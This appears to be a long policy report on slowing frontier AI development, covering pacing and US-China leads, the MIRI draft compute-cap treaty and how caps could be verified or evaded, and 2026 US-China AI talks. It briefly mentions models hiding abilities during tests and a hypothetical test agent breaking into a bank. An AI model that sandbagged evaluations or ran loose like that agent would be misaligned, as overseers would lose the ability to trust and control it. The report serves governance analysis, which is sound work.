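Anthropic committed to the first step alone. That step could make later limits on training runs checkable, though it sets no limits itself. Amodei compares the evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Someone watching a training run can notice much that an auditor reading the company's procedures afterwards would miss. The comparison is incomplete because a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can later send them away, which a bank cannot do with its regulator.

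Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised to adopt embedded evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", and Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* also counts Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, as a supporter. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. This would limit release but not training.

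In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", and pacing. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

Pacing AI development requires a way to measure how fast it is advancing. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who prefers pacing to a pause, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. The existing measurements conflict, which supports his claim. According to the Institute for Progress, Anthropic's own benchmarks put its recent Mythos models on a steeper trend, while independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. Companies that cannot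 agree whether they have sped up will find it hard to agree on how much to slow down. The disagreement also weakens the first of Amodei's reasons for slowing down.

### Thresholds for automated research

The most detailed account of what pacing could mean comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. In August, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) examined the letter's claims in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* and found empirical support for the claim that companies are approaching full automation of AI research. In one project on an open problem in AI safety, for instance, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 percent, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers given similar time. They found less support for the claims that automation would be dangerous and that pacing is a good response, which rest mostly on qualitative arguments.

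In their version of pacing, the government and companies would first specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would then have an incentive to move chips and staff out of that research. It could use them instead to serve customers, develop new applications, make models safer, or help society withstand attacks.

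Suppose the threshold were AI systems designing and running most of a company's experiments without human review. A company that crossed it might reassign half the chips in that programme to alignment research and the rest to serving its paying customers. Its data centres would keep running, and it would keep earning money. Fist and colleagues acknowledge that capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today, because the aim is only to prevent the most dangerous acceleration.

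In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI office, draft the guidelines in advance. These would cover the thresholds, the human oversight that automated research requires, and how to divide resources between improving capabilities and controlling them. But crossing a threshold would only trigger "consideration" of moving resources, and they do not explain what would happen to a company that refused. They are also not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the disadvantages, especially if governments regulate badly, so they chose measures that would be worth taking even if automated research turned out to be harmless.

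Several of these measures concern verification. Reassigned chips use electricity and give off heat just as before, so an inspector would have to know what they were computing. The authors think that the law could enforce such a rule among American companies today, but that an agreement with China would need either intrusive inspections or better technology. They warn that without the technology, pacing "could become a euphemism for pausing", because governments can check a shutdown more easily than a change in what the chips compute.

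By optimistic estimates, barely 50 people in the world work on the technical side of this problem. The Institute for Progress wants CAISI and the industry to set up a consortium that would lend hardware to researchers and build a data centre whose work outsiders could verify. The consortium would also run a contest in which teams sign mock agreements on the use of small clusters of chips and win prizes for breaking an agreement undetected or proving that somebody else had broken one. Intelligence agencies would search for undeclared foreign data centres, because devices installed in declared ones cannot reveal them.

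### The arithmetic of a lead

In the simplest case, a leader that is *L* months ahead and stops for *P* months while its follower continues at the usual rate keeps a lead of *L* − *P* months. If the leader instead works at half speed, it loses half a month of lead every month, so an eight-month lead lasts sixteen months. Either way, a leader that starts eight months ahead can delay reaching a given capability by at most eight months without falling behind.

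Estimates of *L* differ. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* finds that the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. The Institute for Progress puts the lag at around eight months, and David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, has put it at six to nine. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates six to seven months, or 13 to 14 if Chinese developers could not follow closely behind American ones. The table subtracts three possible pause lengths from these estimates. A negative number means China would be ahead.

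| Estimate or assumption | Lead before (months) | After a 3-month pause | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | 6.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | −5.5 |
| Institute for Progress | 8 | 5 | 2 | −4 |
| China cannot follow closely (ChinaTalk, midpoint) | 13.5 | 10.5 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| Two-year lead | 24 | 21 | 18 | 12 |
| China steals the best American model | 0 | −3 | −6 | −12 |

A government that trusted the eight-month estimate and paused for six would expect to keep two months of its lead. If the lower estimate were right, it would keep about two weeks. The estimates also depend on which tests the researchers use, and tests of released models don't measure what companies' unreleased models can do.

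Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, which is more than the present lead allows. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes him accepting that pacing within democracies "will be limited by the lead". Gaining the time he wants would therefore require a much longer lead or Chinese participation.

The subtraction assumes that China advances as fast during the pause as the United States would have. ChinaTalk questions this by comparing Chinese developers to a cyclist who rides in the leader's slipstream. They train on the outputs of American models, adopt efficiency gains that American companies have already shown to work, and read about promising methods. If American progress stopped, they would have less to copy. If their speed during the pause is a fraction *f* of the normal American rate, the remaining lead is *L* − *fP*. For example, if *L* is eight months, *P* is six months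 and *f* is one half, the United States is still five months ahead when the pause ends.

That saving may be small in a short pause, because a follower eight months behind still has eight months of American work to learn from. The value of *f* could also exceed 1. If Chinese developers automated their own research during the pause and doubled their normal rate of progress, the same six months would put China four months ahead. The automation of research that makes Amodei want to slow down therefore also makes it riskier to slow down alone.

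Delaying the public release of a finished model may not shrink the true gap between American and Chinese developers at all. If American companies wait an extra six months, Chinese developers go roughly six months without new models to learn from. Companies could use the delay for testing, but ChinaTalk notes that delaying release is not pacing, since capabilities keep growing inside the companies.

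### Chips, copying and theft

Amodei and the Institute for Progress want to lengthen the lead over China before anyone uses much of it to slow down. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chip-making tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. According to the Institute for Progress, the United States has a 50- to 100-fold advantage over China in producing AI computing power but only about a tenfold advantage in access to it. Washington has approved some chip sales to China, and smugglers supply more chips. Foundries outside China may make chips for Chinese front companies, and Chinese developers can rent American chips through cloud services abroad. The White House says that Kimi K3, the best Chinese model at the time, was trained on rented chips in Thailand.

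The institute estimates that tighter controls could raise the advantage in access to well over a hundredfold and add several months to the lead. Stopping Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models could add about seven more, according to an estimate by American companies that would benefit commercially from such measures. In the best case, the lead might exceed two years, but eight months plus seven is fifteen, so chip controls would have to add at least another nine. Two years looks more like an upper limit than a forecast.

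Some early evidence suggests that controls work. Hindustan Times' *The Jensen Huang Panic*, an opinion column, cites a Reuters report that renewed controls on chips and copying were noticeably slowing Chinese progress within weeks. A few weeks is too short to show how much the lead has grown.

Theft of the model's weights could undo all of this. The Institute for Progress says that AI companies cannot currently stop a well-resourced state from stealing them. The last row of the table is somewhat too pessimistic, because a thief would still need chips to run the model widely and to train its successor. But if the stolen model could do AI research, it would help with that training. A pause also gives thieves more time to steal the best model, and leaves its developer with nothing better if they succeed.

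The institute wants the government to build a data centre secure enough to resist foreign intelligence agencies. A small proof of concept would cost an estimated $37–50 million, which is very little to pay for protecting a lead of months. The data centre would also keep out some of the saboteurs on whom MAIM relies.

### What companies do under competition

A company that pauses alone also shortens its lead over other American companies, which is probably shorter than the national lead over China to begin with. It may lose its customers to one of them long before any Chinese developer catches up. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' situation as a Prisoner's Dilemma.

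Anthropic acknowledged this pressure in February 2026, when it changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for developing more capable models. The change made pausing depend on having a significant lead. If every company adopted the same condition, only a clear leader would ever pause, and in a close race no company would. The condition is reasonable for a company that believes its rivals are less careful, but it also makes Anthropic's restraint least dependable when competition is most intense, which is when Amodei expects companies to cut corners.

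OpenAI's behaviour is more encouraging. Altman said that the Hugging Face breach, the first he had felt "viscerally", forced the company to pause its own model training. So a company will stop mid-race after a bad enough accident. But OpenAI stopped after the damage and decided for itself when it was safe to resume. Such a pause gives engineers time to repair a known fault, but it does not show that a company would give up months of progress over a danger that had not yet appeared.

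Critics also doubt that a company in Anthropic's position should decide the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A rule that slowed everyone equally would preserve its position. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic races to set a good example and so induces others to race. Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Even if he is right, the critics have a good case for limiting the pace by law, and his November essay moves in that direction. The second of his September steps also needs government help, and the Trump administration has so far refused to help with any slowdown.

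### Whether slowing down would hand China the lead

In the 2025 interview, Amodei said it was "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down. Sacks concludes that "every month counts". Their concern applies most strongly to a long pause by one country, as the table shows, and less to most of the measures that safety advocates request.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that concrete safety demands would affect the race by perhaps one or two percent, while America has a tenfold advantage in computing power. It adds that most people who want a full pause want China to join it. The estimate is plausible for testing and reporting rules, but it does not cover Amodei's speed limits, which would have to slow development by far more than one or two percent to have the effect he wants.

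Moving chips to safety research may reduce the American lead less than it appears to, because, according to ChinaTalk, each further step in capability takes several times more compute than the last. Suppose that every doubling of compute brings one equal step. 80,000 Hours puts the American compute advantage at about sixteenfold, which would be worth four steps. If American developers gave half their compute to safety, they would keep an eightfold advantage, worth three steps, and so lose only a quarter of their lead. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate without necessarily needing an agreement with China. That seems right for a modest reallocation if most of the lead comes from compute.

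Even a favourable calculation may not persuade policymakers in Washington. When Qian asked people there how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down, nobody had a clear answer, and the policies she examined implied that a bigger lead is always better. Unless officials name a number, a promise to slow down once the lead is large enough commits them to very little. Qian argues that the obstacle to slowing down is largely psychological, because Americans keep finding new signs that China is catching up and often mistake its ambitions for achievements.

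Widening the American lead to two years would give Chinese leaders more reason to fear a decisive disadvantage, which in the theory of preventive war is a reason to act early. They already regard export controls as a threat, and Chinese state media dismissed Amodei's proposal as an attempt to keep China behind. The measures that would make his second step feasible could therefore make the third harder to achieve. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) called on the two governments to take up pacing together in their September talks, without waiting for a longer lead.

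Chinese developers would eventually reach the dangerous level anyway. The Institute for Progress estimates that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability may be falling at least tenfold a year, so risky capabilities will spread even if the controls hold. An American slowdown would then protect against a Chinese accident only if Chinese developers used what the Americans had learned during it. Amodei said in 2025 that he would be happy for DeepSeek, then the leading Chinese developer, to copy Anthropic's safety methods.

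## Caps on training compute and how they could be verified

With pacing, the leading country slows down only as far as its lead allows. A cap on training compute holds every developer to the same limit, so it can last only if each country can check the others. The most detailed plan for such checks is the draft international agreement that Scher and colleagues, of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, published in November 2025. They believe superintelligence built under present conditions could cause human extinction, whoever builds it, and they want to halt progress towards it, possibly for decades. They concede that the political will for this does not yet exist.

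The idea of a global compute cap predates the draft by Scher and colleagues. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a moratorium based partly on the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Other proposals would let a single international laboratory train models above the limit. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Bilge would set that limit at 10^23 FLOP, and Miotti and Wasil at 10^24. Scher and colleagues make no such exception at first, but they mention a globally monitored project as one possible condition for lifting the restrictions.

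### The MIRI draft

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No oversight |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Advance report with code and data; approval by American and Chinese inspectors on site; approved techniques only |
| Above 10^24 | Banned, with possible exemptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine |
| Above 10^23, for further training of models that predate the agreement | Banned |

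These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by the middle of that year developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more compute than the draft allows. People could keep using those models under the draft. Scher and colleagues set the cap below the current level because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system, and because better algorithms will let developers train more capable models with the same compute.

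Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. The H100 is a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. The main text gives countries 120 days to gather and register these clusters, but an appendix gives a more realistic schedule, with the largest sites registered on the first day and the smallest after two years. Broken chips count as working until inspectors certify their destruction, so that owners cannot report good chips as scrap.

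The United States and China would control the agreement through an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and a technical body would handle daily work. If the Council called for an inspection of a suspected secret site, the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But since the Council must approve each inspection by consensus, the United States or China could apparently veto an inspection of its own territory. This is a serious weakness because the two countries don't trust each other. A veto would arouse suspicion, but the other country still wouldn't know what was at the site.

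Countries could respond to a violation with sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyberattacks, seizures of chips or military strikes. The other members would agree not to treat a measured strike as a provocation. This would make something like the threat behind MAIM a treaty right, and the written limit would make it clearer what triggers that threat. The arrangement would probably work better against a small country than against either of the two main members, since a nuclear power may not keep to the agreement after a strike on its own data centre.

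A country could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its covered chips first. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the NPT and kept building nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

### What inspectors would have to find

The time a run takes to reach a cap is

*t* = *C* / (*N* × *R* × *u*),

where *C* is the cap in FLOP, *N* the number of chips, *R* the top speed of each chip, and *u* the fraction of that speed that training actually achieves. Suppose that *R* is 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly the speed of an H100, and *u* is 40 percent. Then 25,000 chips perform 10^19 useful operations per second and reach 10^26 FLOP in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. A hundred chips reach 10^24 in about 289 days.

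At 700 watts per chip, the 25,000 chips draw 17.5 megawatts before cooling. The 100 chips draw 70 kilowatts and would fit in a room. The next table shows how many chips a violator would need to reach each limit under the same assumptions.

| Limit (FLOP) | Chips needed to reach it in 30 days | Chips needed to reach it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 96,000 | 7,900 |
| 10^25 | 9,600 | 790 |
| 10^24 | 960 | 79 |
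| 10^22 | 10 | 1 |

Scher and colleagues think that a site with 100,000 chips is easy to find and that one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. To break a cap of 10^26, a violator would therefore have to use a site that is easy to find or train for a long time. Given enough time, a violator could break a cap of 10^24 with equipment that inspectors might never find.

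They also assume faster training than this table does, with less precise arithmetic and 50 percent utilisation, so 100 chips would reach 10^24 in 117 days. At that speed, 16 chips would take two years, which is why they let clusters of that size go unmonitored. Under this table's slower assumptions, 16 chips would take almost five years.

Inspectors would not start with a complete list of chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even if the low figure is right and inspectors find 99 percent of the smuggled chips, the missing 1,000 could together perform 10^24 FLOP in 29 days.

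Declared chips create another problem, known as breakout. A government with 100,000 monitored chips in one place could expel the inspectors and complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. The other members would notice at once, but they would have less than a month to persuade it to stop or to disable the site. Scher and colleagues estimate that destroying the chips and the factories that make them would extend this period to a decade or more. They decided against this option because it would also end the ordinary use of AI that the agreement is meant to preserve.

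### A pause button and an agency for AI

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", a system that would let authorities stop training above a threshold. It relies more than the MIRI draft does on controls built into chips and on supply-chain regulation. Governments would set production quotas for AI chips, much as the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets annual quotas for controlled substances, and cloud companies would verify the identity and purpose of anyone renting large amounts of compute.

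Regulatory proposals have used figures of 10^25 FLOP for a training run and 10^20 FLOP per second for a cluster. Reaching the cluster figure takes about 100,000 chips at full speed. At 40 percent utilisation, such a cluster would perform 10^25 FLOP in less than three days. A limit on cluster size at that level would apply only to the largest sites, so it could not replace a check on what each site computes.

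In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a more permissive approach. His International AI Agency would set safety standards, inspect projects and help countries share the benefits of AI, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear power. It would not try to prevent frontier development. Training runs above 10^26 FLOP would receive closer scrutiny, as under Biden's order. The European Union also uses a compute threshold to trigger duties. Regulators might eventually have to approve each frontier run in advance and could refuse a dangerous one, but a developer with a good safety case could train a model of any size.

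His equivalent of the NPT is a Secure Chips Agreement, under which a country could import advanced chips only if the agency had certified its regulation. This gives governments a reason to accept inspectors. The agreement depends on the concentration of the chip industry. Many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the controlled nuclear goods has 6 to 59 manufacturers. The offer becomes less attractive as a country learns to make its own chips, as China is trying to do.

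Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models in a joint public-private project, and that they make agreements with adversaries in the last phase. China would therefore have to accept inspection while its rivals pooled their resources to stay ahead. Soviet leaders rejected the Baruch Plan over a similar imbalance. The MIRI draft avoids this imbalance by giving the two countries equal votes and the same ceiling, but the United States would have to give up its lead.

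### Verification, layer by layer

No single method can verify a cap, because inspectors have to know both where the chips are and what they are doing.

| Method | What it can find | What it misses | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers | Sales and transfers that do not match declared stocks | Smuggled chips; what any chip computes | Sellers have records; an international register is only a proposal |
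| Satellites and power data | Sites with about 10,000 chips or more | Small sites; the purpose of the computing | Available now |
| On-site inspection | Missing or undeclared chips, and tampering | Sites that nobody suspects | Routine for nuclear plants; voluntary promises by some AI companies |
| Workload checks | Training disguised as permitted work | Chips outside declared sites | Early research |
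| Devices on chips | Runs that exceed a budget; chips that have moved | Older chips; owners able to defeat the device | Simple versions feasible; secure ones probably years away |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects and false declarations | Small or very loyal teams | Protection in some domestic laws |

A chip register lets inspectors compare the records of chip-makers and distributors with what each data centre declares. Future chips are easier to track than existing ones. Scher and colleagues report that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and that two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at those factories could record each chip before anyone can divert it. These inspections would not cover China's own chip industry unless China admitted inspectors too.

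**Satellites and power data.** Satellites can detect a large data centre's substations, transmission lines and heat. Aluminium smelters and desalination plants use similar amounts of electricity, so Scher and colleagues suggest visiting every smelter to check that nobody has secretly converted it into a data centre. Satellites and power data can confirm that a site has shut down, but they can't show whether an active site is training a model or running a busy chatbot.

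Inspectors inside a data center can count chips, check seals and install cameras. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places two resident inspectors in each commercial nuclear plant. The nearest equivalent in AI is the outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit. These evaluators will not work for a foreign government or a treaty body, so they would do little to reassure the Chinese government.

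**Workloads.** The operator declares what its chips have computed, and inspectors rerun a random sample to see whether the results match. They can also restrict the connections between chips, because with 2025 methods, training requires chips to exchange much more data than inference, the running of a finished model. Belfield describes a less intrusive check, in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to random chips without learning the content of their work. A chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared run.

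A low cap is much harder to verify by sampling. Suppose a site with 100,000 chips runs all year at the assumed speed and hides one illegal run among its legal work. A run of 10^26 FLOP is about 8 percent of the site's computing, so 37 random samples give a 95 percent chance of hitting it. A run of 10^24 FLOP is less than a thousandth, and the same chance requires about 3,800 samples. Automation could make that many samples practical, but only if the operator's record of its own computing is complete. The verifiable data centre that the Institute for Progress wants would be a place to try automated sampling.

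Al Ramiah and colleagues describe flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which are sealed modules in which a small processor monitors everything an AI chip does. The processor would attach a receipt to each intermediate result, recording how many operations went into it. Adding up the receipts would give the total for a finished model, even one trained on many chips. Without some way to link the work of different chips, a developer could evade a per-chip limit by splitting a large training run into small pieces.

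An offline licence is simpler. It gives each chip a budget of operations, and the chip stops or slows down when the budget runs out. At the assumed speed, a budget of 10^21 operations lasts 29 days, after which an authority can refuse to renew it. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate that firmware licences could be ready within a year, but rate their resistance to tampering as low. The sealed modules would resist tampering much better but need several years of research. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues considered two to five more years the most relevant estimate for secure devices and knew of no significant recent progress. They want inspectors on site or the chips switched off until the devices are ready.

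A licence also gives power to whoever issues it. China is unlikely to accept chips that an American official could disable. Both countries could approve the device's design and share control of the keys. Alternatively, Scher and colleagues suggest that each country could hold a switch that could permanently shut down the other's clusters. These switches would deter breakout, but a false alarm or a stolen key could destroy a large part of a country's computing power.

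**Whistleblowers.** The draft would cancel confidentiality agreements that stop people from reporting violations, and offer whistleblowers and their families asylum. Whistleblowers may be the best way to learn about a secret project on a military base, where satellite images show only a roof. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowing as very useful for international verification even when a project uses only 16 chips. That seems optimistic, because a project of that size might employ only a few people, all chosen for their loyalty.

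Several imperfect detection methods can together be a strong deterrent. If three methods each have an even chance of missing a secret project, and their failures are independent, all three will miss it only one time in eight. But a government that hides a site from inspectors will also falsify its sales records and choose its staff carefully, so the methods will tend to fail together.

### How caps erode

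A fixed cap allows more capable models every year. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If so, a result that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in two years. The Institute for Progress has since suggested that the factor may be at least ten. The table shows what it would take under each estimate to match, in 116 days, a result that takes 10^26 FLOP today, using chips no faster than today's.

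| Years from now | Threefold gain: FLOP | Chips | Tenfold gain: FLOP | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 25,000 | 10^26 | 25,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 8,300 | 10^25 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2,800 | 10^24 | 250 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 930 | 10^23 | 25 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 310 | 10^22 | 3 |

The strict limit in the MIRI draft would permit the equivalent of today's 10^26 run after two years at the tenfold rate, or a little over four years at the threefold rate. The limit on unmonitored chips would also have to fall, from 16 to about five after one year and to less than one after three, when inspectors would be looking for individual computers.

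These rates come from years when thousands of researchers could run large experiments. A cap would probably slow the gains, since researchers can confirm that some ideas work only by testing them at large scale. But progress also comes in jumps. According to the same 2024 research, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of gains at the threefold rate.

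For this reason, Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as training. Their draft covers research on more efficient training methods, training across many small sites, and better AI chips, but leaves most work on specific applications unrestricted. Officials would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. An unapproved method found in a monitored training run would be evidence of forbidden research.

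The research ban seems the hardest provision in the draft to verify and the easiest to abuse, but without it the cap would need constant tightening. The leading companies employ perhaps 5,000 technical researchers, of whom only hundreds may be essential, so monitoring them is conceivable. But some 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and a new algorithm can begin as a few lines on a whiteboard. It is also unclear how far the US government can restrict such ideas. It claims control over some privately produced information about nuclear weapons, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this is constitutional.

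AI systems may also do the research themselves. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that running existing models could do much to advance superintelligence. That judgement looks dated now that Anthropic's models have outperformed human researchers on a safety problem. If permitted models can find better training methods, inspectors will have to check what people use them for, which is more intrusive than checking for training.

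**Reinforcement learning.** The MIRI draft also covers reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the developer scores a model's attempts at tasks, and sets a lower compute cap for improving older models. But generating those attempts doesn't require fast connections between chips, because the developer runs the model as it would for a customer. Restricting those connections would therefore hinder reinforcement learning less than ordinary training.

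Distillation trains a small model on a better model's outputs, and the draft does not count the better model's training compute towards the small model's total. Older models above the cap will remain available as teachers, and some have published weights that nobody can withdraw. Inspectors could spot distillation in a monitored run, because they see the training data, but not in a run below 10^22 FLOP.

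**Dispersed training.** Al Ramiah and colleagues point to research at Google DeepMind that achieved comparable results with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between chips, which makes it easier to spread a training run over several sites. At the speed assumed above, five sites with 16 chips each could reach 10^24 FLOP in a year, while 10^26 would take about 500 such sites. The draft treats chips that work together as one cluster however far apart they are, but inspectors would first have to find out that the chips were connected.

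### Limiting capability instead

A cap on capability would not erode in this way, because a dangerous model would be illegal however little compute it took to train. Scher and colleagues would prefer such a cap, but they settled for one on compute because a developer can calculate how much compute a run will use before it begins, and can't do the same for the model's abilities.

Belfield recommends testing during training, which would help. Weekly tests would give an inspector 16 chances to stop a 116-day run. But as Al Ramiah and colleagues object, a test covers only the dangers its designers thought of. A model may also hide an ability during the test or gain one afterwards from better prompts or tools. A government could therefore comply with every test and still end up with a system above the cap.

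Al Ramiah and colleagues would use tests to adjust the compute cap. If a score that used to require 10^24 FLOP now required only a quarter of that, the cap would fall to 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, with a further margin for errors in the tests. They would use a broad set of tests because the aim is to measure general progress, not to identify each danger. The MIRI draft also lets its technical body test models and propose new limits.

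Tightening a cap is politically difficult. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can tighten a limit immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both the United States and China approve it. If they disagree, the old limit stands and the cap gets weaker. If the cap instead fell automatically each year unless both countries agreed to stop, a government that wanted to keep the existing limit would need the other's agreement. Such a schedule would also be harder to negotiate, because each government would be promising to accept future limits before it could estimate what it would have to give up.

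### The checks that each framing demands

A government that wants primacy mainly needs to control chips abroad. It can do this with export licences, location checks and rules for cloud customers, none of which gives foreigners access to American data centres. These measures can slow a rival down, but they cannot show the rival that American developers are keeping to a limit. A government that fears misuse can use many of the same measures to keep large amounts of compute from terrorists.

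Deterrence by sabotage requires knowing about the rival's projects, and spies can provide some of that knowledge without the rival's permission. But a government that discovers a forbidden training run by breaking into a network may be unable to prove it to anyone else without revealing how it knows, so espionage is a poor basis for settling treaty disputes.

If the threat is a system that nobody can control, each country needs assurance about everyone's training, including its own. That requires reciprocal inspection, which must include military computers because each side will otherwise suspect the other of moving the forbidden work there. The MIRI draft allows more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites. This would protect some secrets, but it relies on the least ready technology.

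Registers and power monitoring would probably be the easiest checks for China to accept, but they cannot verify even a cap of 10^26 on their own, because a legal data centre with 25,000 chips could exceed it in four months while appearing to serve customers. Without workload checks, the two governments would have to keep their data centres small or switch them off. Scher and colleagues require a shutdown wherever inspectors cannot confirm what the chips are doing. A government that counts AI development as part of its security might give up less by admitting inspectors than by accepting these restrictions.

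## What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

A verified cap on training compute would need the consent of both the United States and China. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. They agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents and, according to the United States, to keep humans involved in major military operations, but they did not agree to limit or inspect training runs.

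### From Beijing to Washington

In May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two governments were discussing guardrails for the most powerful models, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Hindustan Times' *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit cites Iran agreement*, which covers the official results of the Beijing summit, mentions rare earths, aircraft and beef but not AI. The May agreement was probably only an understanding to keep talking.

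Bessent did not think the talks would be happening if China were leading in AI. He wanted to start from American best practices and values and "roll those out to the world". A Chinese negotiator could reasonably take that as an invitation to accept American rules. In June he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

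Economic officials discussed a communication channel in New York on 20 September (eNCA, *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China*, 2026). Four days later, as the Washington summit opened, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). At the summit, Xi urged safeguards that would keep AI "under human control" (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). The two positions are closer than they sound, because Chinese officials want to control AI without slowing its development.

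The White House's fact sheet on the summit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for SI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the fact sheet's promise to hold the next exchange by November. Both governments confirmed the channel and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Trump also said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

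### What an incident channel could do

Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". If an agent that an American company was testing broke into a Chinese bank, Chinese investigators might trace the attack to American servers and suspect the NSA. A warning from Washington could correct the mistake and help the bank contain the agent.

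China would have to believe the warning, though, and a government that had ordered the attack could also blame a runaway agent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese officials first put the chance of an accident at 30 percent. They expect Washington to send a warning after every accident, and also after half of its deliberate attacks once China has discovered them. A warning sent after discovery then raises their estimate only to 46 percent. A warning sent before discovery is more convincing, because an attacker would rarely reveal an operation that nobody had noticed. If the officials expect Washington to send such an early warning in one deliberate attack out of ten, it raises their estimate to 81 percent.

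The channel is therefore most useful if it is fast, but American arrangements do not ensure that it will be. Washington cannot warn Beijing about an incident until it learns of it, and AI companies have been slow to disclose their incidents.

It is also unclear whether the channel works yet. Bessent described it again on 10 November but, according to the American state-funded broadcaster VOA, did not say whether it was operating. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Berkowitz had noted in September that nobody had said which incidents were serious enough to report. The governments may have settled these details in private, but news reports on the Shenzhen summit mention no test or use of the channel.

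### Testing before release

In his 10 November speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command". He added that their interests would not always coincide, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

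An exchange like this could eventually support a limit on training, since a cap on capability requires a test that both countries accept. But sharing a testing method does not oblige anyone to use it or to stop if a model fails. A company may also have used a model internally for months before a pre-release test.

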